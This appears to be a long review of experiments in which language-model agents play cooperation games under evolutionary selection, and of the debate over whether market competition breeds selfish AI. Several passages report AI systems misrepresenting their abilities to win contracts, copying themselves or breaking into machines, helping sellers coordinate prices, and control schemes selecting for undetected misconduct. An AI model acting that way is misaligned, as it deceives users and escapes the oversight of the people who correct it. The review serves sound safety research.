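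Repeating an experiment can also change its result. In both of their papers, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social media users with GPT-5.2, using 30 runs per condition. They measured how strongly users interacted with others who shared their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The May version reported that showing each user ten posts instead of five raised this score by 0.03, a significant increase, and that making users more active had no significant effect. In the October version, showing more posts changed the score by only 0.001, while making users more active produced a clear increase of 0.07.

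### More Moran runs and the same 75 programs

The Moran studies repeat the selection process many times. If a disposition takes over in a share p of n runs, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a share near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.2 with 500. Halving it takes four times as many runs. The standard error of the difference between two such shares is larger, about 7 points with 100 runs each and 3 with 500 each.

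Zúñiga Bolívar found an example of this error's effect. In 100 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative programs appeared to take over more often with noise than without it, unlike those of the other models. But in 500 runs, noise lowered their share by 6 points, an ordinary decline.

More runs give a more accurate estimate of the chance of takeover for the 75 programs in the set, but the takeover formula can already estimate that chance from their average payoffs. Extra runs, like repeated tournaments, don't show how a different set of programs from the same model would do.

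For GPT-4o's Default programs, for example, the formula gives the aggressive disposition a 21% chance of taking over from a balanced start. Suppose, for illustration, that the average payoffs of individual aggressive programs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points per round. The average of 25 such programs would then have a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1. If a second set of 25 earned 0.1 more against every opponent and nothing else changed, the chance of takeover would be 26%, and if it earned 0.1 less, 16%. More runs would not reduce this uncertainty of about 5 points, which is as large as the error from 100 runs and more than twice the error from 500.

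The only direct evidence on the number of runs comes from an unplanned comparison. When Zúñiga Bolívar replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro's incomplete Refine set of 7 programs with a full set of 75, the most frequent winner changed from neutral to cooperative. A change isn't surprising when the first set had only 7 programs, and two full sets would probably differ less.

Writing ten new sets per model in all three prompt styles would take only about 6,750 calls, roughly a fifth as many as Payne and Alloui-Cros used in their seven tournaments. Repeatedly drawing 25 programs at random from the existing 25, allowing repeats, and recomputing the payoffs each time would need no new calls. This is a weaker check because it can't reveal kinds of strategy that the model didn't write the first time.

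### What a tournament must report

A ranking of models is believable only if its authors report:

- the complete prompts, including what they tell a model about its opponent, and the ranking under several rewordings and layouts of the same content
- the ranking with all payoffs multiplied by another number and, if the claim covers more than English, in other languages
- how many times they ran the whole tournament from the start, and how much the ranking varied between those runs
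- for tournaments between programs, how many separate sets of programs each model wrote, and the results for each set
- the list of opponents, the termination probability, the noise and the selection rule, with the neutral baseline for each starting population
- the exact model versions and temperatures, and how many replies they could not read (Ye and colleagues count such a reply as a defection, so a layout that garbles answers would make a model look hostile)
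- how large a change in the scores would overturn their conclusion, a limit that they set before seeing the results

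## Games with many players

Nearly all the tournaments so far consist of two-player matches, in which a player who retaliates hurts only the opponent who defected. In a large anonymous group, players learn how many others cooperated but not who. A player can then punish a defector only by defecting too, which hurts the cooperators just as much.

### Why retaliation is weak in a large group

Willis and colleagues (2026) studied this with the public goods game. Each of n players keeps 1 unit or puts it into the pot, which grows by a factor k before all players share it equally. If c players contribute, each player's payoff for the round is

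k × c ÷ n, plus 1 for a player who kept the unit

The researchers set k to 2. In a group of four with three contributors, each contributor gets 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and the defector gets 2.5. If all four contribute, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. A contributed unit returns only 2 ÷ n to the contributor, which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

A player who stops contributing lowers every other player's payoff by the same amount, 2 ÷ n. In a group of 64, one player's retaliation lowers a defector's payoff by 0.03 units, too little to deter anybody. Retaliation matters only if many players join in, which ends cooperation for the whole group.

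Suppose that some players are strict reciprocators, who contribute in the first round and then only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. The others always defect, and groups form at random. If reciprocators make up a share p of a large population and matches last r rounds, they outscore defectors when

p^(n−1) × (r − 1) > 1 − 2 ÷ n

The left side is the chance that all the other members are reciprocators, times the 1 unit per round that this earns after the first round. The right side is the net cost of the first contribution. Reciprocators therefore need at least these shares of the population:

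| | 20 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 30% | 8% |
| Groups of 64 | 95% | 90% |

In two-player matches of 1,000 rounds, tit-for-tat needed to make up 0.05% of the population to spread. Longer matches hardly help tit-for-tat in groups of 64, because a group that large almost always contains a defector.

Tolerant programs avoid this collapse, but defectors can exploit them. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical group-minded program contributes if at least half of its opponents did in the previous round. In a group of 64, 31 players could defect every round without such programs reacting, and each would earn 1 unit more per round than the contributors.

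### Three games

Willis and colleagues compared the fingerprints of 9,216 programs, 512 for each combination of game, instruction ("Collective", meaning group-minded, or "Selfish") and model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini). In the prompt, they told the models that players were anonymous and could not communicate, and that the opponents came from other AI systems and shared no norms. Every match lasted 20 rounds, and the programs had access to that number.

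In the collective risk game, each player either keeps a unit, which earns 1, or contributes it. Everyone also gets 2 if at least half the group contributes. The group earns most when exactly half contributes, because further contributions add nothing, and least when it is one contributor short of half.

In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows. Suppose four players start with a full stock of 16. If all hold back, each takes 2, and the remaining 8 regrow to 16. If one player harvests intensively, that player takes 4, and the remaining 6 regrow to 13.5. If all four do, they get 4 each and leave nothing for later rounds. If the same share of players holds back every round, the growth formula implies that the stock survives only if that share is above two thirds.

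The researchers reported welfare as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest total payoffs possible. These percentages mean different things in the three games:

- In the public goods game, the percentage equals the share of moves in which players contributed.
- In the collective risk game, a group of 64 that never contributes scores 24%, because narrowly missing the threshold is worse.
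- In the common pool game, 0% means that the group harvested one full stock in total, and 100% means 10.5 full stocks.

### How welfare falls as selfish programs multiply

Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's group-minded and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They drew 200 random groups for each mixture.

| Game | Sturdiest model | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Gemini | Good welfare even in all-selfish groups. With Claude and GPT, welfare collapsed when the group-minded share was around 40%. |
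| Collective risk | Claude | High welfare with about 40% group-minded programs. GPT needed about 45% and Gemini 50%. |
| Common pool | Gemini, in groups of 4 | Good welfare in every mixture. In groups of 64, even all-group-minded groups reached only 50%. |

Gemini did well in the public goods game because its selfish programs were mild. They were far more likely to contribute in the first round than the other models' selfish programs. GPT's selfish programs drove groups close to the lowest possible welfare.

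In the collective risk game, welfare peaked when about half the programs were group-minded. Above that share, groups contributed too much, and a group of 64 in which everyone contributes scores only 75%. Hitting a threshold exactly is hard for players who see only a total. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), language models received feedback only about the whole group, and their coordination worsened as groups grew, often more than in human groups. Some people, but no models, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate.

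In the common pool game, Claude's and GPT's group-minded programs reached high welfare on their own at every group size. Their welfare fell as groups grew only when selfish programs were in the majority.

### Imitation among 512 users

In the imitation experiment, the 512 users played in random groups of 4 or of 64 and copied one another's setups under the Fermi rule. The table shows the average percentage of users with each setup over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. The neutral baseline is about 17% each.

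| Setup | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, group-minded | 13 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude, selfish | 24 | 31 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Gemini, group-minded | 17 | 4 | 43 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini, selfish | 27 | 13 | 41 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT, group-minded | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT, selfish | 9 | 38 | 2 | 65 | 80 | 29 |
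| **All group-minded** | 40 | 18 | 56 | 11 | 9 | 19 |
| **Welfare** | 65 | 57 | 91 | 4 | 23 | 15 |

In groups of 64, selfish setups took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23%, no better than the 24% that a group gets if nobody ever contributes. In the common pool game it was 15%, which means that groups harvested about 2.4 full stocks in 20 rounds, when 10.5 were possible.

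In groups of four playing the public goods game, players contributed in 65% of moves, although only 40% of users had the group-minded instruction. Even if the group-minded programs contributed every time, the selfish ones must have contributed in at least 42% of their moves.

### Group selection and reciprocity

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results in small groups. When half the users are group-minded, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of them, while a group of 64 almost never does. If such groups do much better than the rest, the group-minded instruction can spread even though selfish users earn more within mixed groups.

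This effect is a form of reciprocity, and random grouping alone can't produce it. If group-minded programs always contributed and selfish ones never did, users of the selfish programs would earn 0.5 units more per round on average than the others in random groups of four, whatever the mixture. Group-minded programs can earn more only if they keep contributing in good groups and stop in bad ones, as the strict reciprocators above do. This works when a group is small enough to have no defectors.

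One of the paper's checks supports this reading. It raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out lucky groupings. In groups of four, the group-minded share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell from 56% to 54% in the common pool game. If lucky groupings had sustained cooperation, the share should have fallen more.

The results depend more on the selection strength, β. Each cell gives the group-minded share of users, then welfare, both in percent.

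| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53 / 71 | 40 / 65 | 18 / 49 |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26 / 67 | 18 / 57 | 24 / 56 |
| Common pool, 4 | 61 / 83 | 56 / 91 | 12 / 94 |
| Public goods, 64 | 23 / 19 | 11 / 4 | 4 / 1 |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24 / 26 | 9 / 23 | 3 / 24 |
| Common pool, 64 | 36 / 24 | 19 / 15 | 6 / 8 |

Groups of 64 did worse than groups of four in every game and at every selection strength. In the common pool game with groups of four, though, stronger selection raised welfare to 94% while the share of users with a group-minded setup fell to 12%. By then 87% of users had Gemini's selfish setup, whose programs harvest sustainably in small groups, so the share of users with a selfish instruction is a poor measure of how well a population does.

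### Why the two-player tournaments ended better

In the two-player experiments by Willis and colleagues (2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar, aggressive programs took over less often than their neutral baseline in every noise-free condition with a balanced start. In the many-player study, selfish setups exceeded their 50% baseline in five of the six conditions.

Group size accounts for much of this, since the runs with 4 and 64 players otherwise had the same design. But selfish users were also the majority in two of the three games with groups of four, so other differences probably matter too:

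- Matches lasted 20 rounds instead of 1,000, so a defector had less future cooperation to lose.
- A selfish program can cooperate while that pays and defect in the last round. The aggressive programs mostly opened with a defection and provoked retaliation.
- Most neutral programs played like cooperative ones, so about two thirds of the two-player populations reciprocated at the start. Only half the users in the many-player study began with the group-minded instruction.
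- Users could choose among three models, so GPT's selfish programs could profit from other models' group-minded ones. In the two-player studies, every program in a population came from the same model.

The effect of group size also includes a change in incentives, because k stayed at 2 and a contributor's own return fell from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64. People don't always cooperate less in larger groups. According to *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011), experiments have found that groups of 40 or 100 people provide public goods more efficiently than groups of 4 or 10. Setting k to 32 for groups of 64 would keep the return at 0.5 and isolate the effect of size.

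A two-player run would connect the two designs, but it would need a smaller k. At k = 2, a contributor in a pair gets the whole unit back, so there is no dilemma.

### Contributing whatever the risk

The October 2026 study *Cooperation Without Adaptation* had models choose every move in a different collective risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds, seeing what every player gave. If the pool misses 120 units, all players lose their savings with probability p. If everyone pays a fair share of 20 units, each player keeps 20 for certain. If no one pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only when p is at least 50%.

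Each model played 110 games against its own copies, at 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible play would average 25.5. All the models except Grok 4.20 gave roughly the fair share at every positive risk, and all except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk of disaster was zero. Qwen3-235B gave its share for nine rounds and then almost always nothing in the tenth, so its groups just missed the target.

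This might be partly because the prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's own goal. When the researchers told players that only their own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at 10% risk. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk (7.7 units) and the fair share at 90% risk.

Fixed habits like these can fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

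The researchers also calculated which model would spread under Fermi imitation. Two players in the same group face the same pool and the same risk, so the one who gives less earns more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. Under this selection, groups reached the target in 47% of games at 90% risk, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. In a population of 30 with random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because a model that made its own groups fail was now at a disadvantage against agents from other groups. The winners changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models.

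This is compatible with the finding that larger groups do worse, because Willis and colleagues varied the group size in a population of 512, whereas this study varied the population and kept groups at six.

### Contracts, mediators and punishment

In their CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues also tried contracts, mediators and the other arrangements on a public goods game with three players. A player gains 0.5 units by defecting, which means not contributing. A contract that made each defector pay 0.3 units to each of the other two would turn that gain into a loss of 0.1, whatever the others did. A mediator can cooperate on the players' behalf if all of them delegate to it, and otherwise defect for those who did. Each model proposed a contract or mediator, and the players voted on which to use.

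The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma, two players | Public goods game, three players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% |
| Repeated play with the same players | 77% | 33% |
| New players each round, with their past moves | 41% | 17% |
| The same, plus how their earlier partners behaved | 36% | 10% |
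| Mediator | 83% | 47% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% |

Repetition helped at most half as much with three players as with two, although the two games' payoffs also differ. Only contracts worked equally well in both games. They penalize each defector individually, which retaliation in a group can't do. This requires knowing who defected, so contracts would not work in the anonymous games of Willis and colleagues.

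In repeated games, selection among the six models raised the three-player result from 33% to 99%. The players saw one another's moves, and a group of three is small enough for reciprocity to work.

Punishment can also target individuals, but language models use it unevenly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, players could join a group whose members were able to spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people in a similar experiment. It almost always rewarded instead of punishing, while people punished more than they rewarded. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4. Another, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, contributed 12.6 but earned only 37 tokens per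 round, less than the 40 that players would have earned if they had contributed nothing and neither rewarded nor punished each other.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open-weight models in four-player public goods games. Letting players pay to punish each other lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 53% of a player's endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never punished. But several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so their contributions could hardly have risen.

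Another approach is to change what users imitate. In the mathematical model in *When groups attract* (2026), cooperation spread at a lower return on contributions when players copied members of successful groups than when they copied successful individuals. Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. The prompts they evolved collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals and stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

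## Whether deployed AI agents face selection of this kind

In all these tournaments, researchers set a rule that scores determine which agents multiply. Nobody has set such a rule for the AI assistants that people and companies use, so whether the results apply to them depends on whether similar selection happens without one.

### What selection needs

The usual test for selection consists of three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Members of a population must differ, their successors must inherit the differences, and the differences must cause some members to leave more successors than others. The conditions don't require genes or living things. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that ordinary markets meet them, since products differ, most new products descend from older ones, and buyers decide which lines continue.

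Among AI agents, copying can happen at several levels:

| What passes on | How versions come to differ | Why some spread more |
|---|---|---|
| A user's choice of model and instruction | People adjust what they copy from others | Satisfied users keep and recommend their setup |
| An agent's prompt, memory and tools | A developer, or the agent itself, rewrites them | Companies keep the agents that earn money |
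| A whole model | Developers retrain it or use its outputs to train a successor | Developers build on models that sell or do well on tests |

When users only switch between existing models, market shares change but no new traits appear, as in the Moran process. New traits come from rewriting and retraining. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lines of descent as the population, and compares the training of a single model to the growth of one organism.

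These processes differ from biological evolution in ways that affect their speed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates selection among existing variants from "Lamarckian" evolution, in which successors inherit improvements that an earlier model or agent learned. An agent that writes a useful trick into its memory file can pass it on immediately. Companies also borrow from each other, so a trait can spread to a rival's product even if the original product gains no customers. In the tournaments with selection, a disposition usually spreads only because agents that have it do well.

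Deployed agents therefore meet Lewontin's conditions at least loosely. The dispute is over what follows from that.

### The argument that competition favours harmful traits

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known version of the argument in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because companies and countries compete. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

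The middle step depends on competition between companies. A company that hands decisions to the most effective agent available beats a more cautious rival, and Hendrycks expects the most effective agents to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". These traits can spread even if no developer wants them.

Hendrycks accepts that altruism can evolve among relatives or through reciprocity, but he thinks neither is likely to restrain AI systems that surpass people at everything. Reciprocity made cooperation spread in most of the two-player tournaments, but those tournaments can't test his claim. Players in the iterated prisoner's dilemma always need each other's cooperation to earn 3 points per round, while an AI system that surpassed people at everything might have nothing to gain from their cooperation.

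Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. They consider ecosystem scenarios more dangerous but do not think breeder scenarios are safe. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait made the species harder to control, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape from them.

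According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, the three also warn that any imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The danger could arise before AI reaches superhuman intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals with no intelligence.

Some who worry about AI evolution, such as Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao in their 2026 article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, don't blame selfishness.

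### The argument that people are still the breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover selective breeding as well as selection in the wild, but the prediction of selfishness follows only from selection in the wild, where nobody chooses the parents. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw.

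Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition reduces safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers wanted safety and regulators required it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. The two concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings poorly. They also concede that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people breed fighting dogs and could breed military AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be a grave danger.

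Müller and colleagues objected that this picture assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Dog breeds came from thousands of owners with different wishes, and he argues that such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one dominant type. He adds that decades of selecting chess programs for strength haven't made them harder to control.

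Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, however the deception arises, and that tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that a deceptive language model has no stake in the deception, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

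His reply seems too strong for a commercial market. If an agent wins customers by overstating its abilities, and companies copy the agents that win customers, then its future copies do depend on the deception. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zonghao Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

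The airline comparison is also limited because passengers die in crashes and so have reason to avoid unsafe airlines, while the harm in a social dilemma falls mainly on others. The 512 simulated users in the study by Willis and colleagues were breeders in Boudry's sense, since they knew which instruction they were copying. In groups of 64, most still ended up with a selfish instruction, and everybody did badly. Variety didn't protect them either, because users who all wanted higher payoffs converged on the same few setups.

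These users spread selfish instructions, but their agents developed no drive for survival or power. The simulation supports the worry that competition can favour behaviour that harms others, but it provides no evidence for the larger claim that AI systems will come to want control.

### A market in which accuracy collapsed

Pilgrim and colleagues built two arithmetic markets that show how a harmful trait can spread although nobody chooses it. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 94%. The other charged 1 unit per output token and didn't penalise errors, and accuracy fell to 10%.

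Agents in the first round answered 37% of the questions correctly and used about 310 tokens each. At those rates, the average agent lost about 210 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt in the fifth. To break even, it had to answer 80% correctly in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens in the second.

Prompts in the first market came to include "Double-check your calculations", and those in the second came to include "Silence is mandatory". Token use in the second market fell only to 160, so the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end and was still under pressure to write less.

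The second market paid nothing for errors, but shorter answers tended to have more of them. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and the link was about as strong without any market, so selection on one trait also changed the other. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts could have been scheming, because the agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and kept no memory, and the model knew nothing about the market.

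In the control condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose to 67% and token use rose from 310 to 383. The rewriting model probably tended to write fuller instructions, which led to more written-out reasoning.

Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the 67% without selection. Token use in the accuracy market rose to 443, but the rise did not differ significantly from the drift in the control. That market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, against two in the control, so it had less rewriting and probably less drift.

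Boudry could fairly call this careless breeding. He and Friederich mention that breeders have sometimes made potatoes poisonous by accident. The experiment also leaves out customers, who would presumably abandon a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the danger to be greater where buyers can't or don't check the work. The selection pressure is realistic, though, because most AI services pay for tokens.

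Pilgrim and colleagues link their result to the question of whether aligning each model is enough or the whole population needs attention too, which comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. The market changed the agents' behaviour without changing the model, which suggests that testing the model alone would have missed the problem.

### How tournaments differ from deployment

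Fixed payoffs in the tournaments limit the damage any one move can do. A cooperator loses 3 points when its opponent defects, out of a possible 3,000 in a 1,000-round match. A deployed agent that falls for a fraud could lose its user's savings at once, and retaliating afterwards wouldn't bring them back. Tournaments therefore probably understate what aggression can gain. They also overstate conflict, because researchers choose games that reward cheating, and many ordinary transactions don't.

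Most players have no lasting identity and can't sign contracts, so the results for large groups look worse than they would if agents had reputations or enforceable agreements. Two-player matches have the opposite bias, since they guarantee up to 1,000 rounds with an opponent that can't leave, whereas a deployed agent might cheat once and return under another name.

Communication also creates a risk, since agents may cooperate against everyone else. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Yingtao Tian in which a language model's strategic advice led two sellers to coordinate their prices. A tournament would score that as successful cooperation, even though it harms the buyers.

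Humans don't intervene during a tournament, but in deployment developers retrain models that misbehave, platforms suspend accounts and users switch agents off. Tournaments therefore overstate how well open aggression survives. But if Müller and colleagues are right about imperfect control, human intervention also favours misconduct that inspectors overlook. Tournaments without inspectors would miss this effect and so underestimate the risk of hidden misconduct.

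In most tournaments, copying depends on score alone. The imitation model of Willis and colleagues leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would weaken selection. Weaker selection in that study usually left more users with the group-minded instruction, so the simulation probably underestimates their number. It may also overestimate that number by assuming that users know roughly how well their peers are doing. Real users may copy whatever looks successful, including an agent that merely reports success.

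Developers can also bypass imitation by updating a default prompt, which changes every agent that uses it without any matches or scores. Such an update could quickly remove or spread a harmful trait.

Luck matters less in larger populations. By the Moran formula, a type with a steady 10% lead that starts with a third of the population takes over 47% of the time among 12 agents, but 98% of the time among 120. Small tournaments thus understate how reliably the higher-scoring type would win in a large population, whether that type is cooperative or aggressive.

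In the Moran and imitation studies, no new strategies could appear once selection had begun. Their reassuring results therefore don't address the critics' main fear, that selection will produce traits nobody foresaw. Willis and colleagues suggest that later work could add strategies that change during play, a wider choice of actions, and communication.

The models were often small or out of date, and in 2026 Willis and colleagues ran theirs at low reasoning effort to limit costs. Stronger models might exploit others more effectively, or they might be quicker to predict that exploitation leads to retaliation. Cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next but rose among Google's, so the direction of the bias from using weaker models is unknown.

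### What developers and system designers could test

Willis and colleagues propose two of their analyses as inexpensive checks before release: fingerprinting a model's group-minded and selfish programs, and running games that mix the two kinds in groups of different sizes. In the mixed games, groups with a group-minded majority should at least do well, and ideally welfare should fall gradually, not collapse, as the selfish share grows.

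The imitation simulation is intended for people who design systems in which agents meet, such as an online service that many assistants share. Each assistant gains by sending more requests, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everybody. A designer who finds that selfish setups take over in a simulation of such a service can add reputations, communication or limits on use before launch. Developers could also test whether training or a group-minded default prompt changes which setups win, though nobody has yet shown that either would.

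Willis and colleagues released their 2025 benchmark so that others can test each new model and see whether the balance between aggressive and cooperative strategies is shifting. Retesting matters because a model's successor may behave quite differently.

Za and colleagues predict a model's other choices from a short set of scenarios, which could serve as a first check that takes less work. They also found that a model cooperates with its own copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does, and that it cooperates equally with a stranger whose choices are similarly linked to its own. Testing a model only against its own copies may therefore overstate how well it would cooperate with agents from other developers.

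None of these checks asks whether an agent can evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Rewards, sales, engagement or the evasion of controls favour some versions.
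- The system has access to browsers, cloud computing or other outside resources.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each version's ancestry, and regulators or auditors would hold releases to fixed limits. For example, an agent could not buy computing power or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke any variant.

Such limits would address the ecosystem scenario directly but would do much less about Willis's imitating users or Pilgrim's token market, where the agents never copied themselves and were selected by outside rules. For those cases, a company could test its own pricing and replacement rules on a simulated population before launch. It would need to measure traits that the rules don't reward, such as accuracy when they reward only low cost, and include a control without selection to separate the effect of its rules from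 drift.
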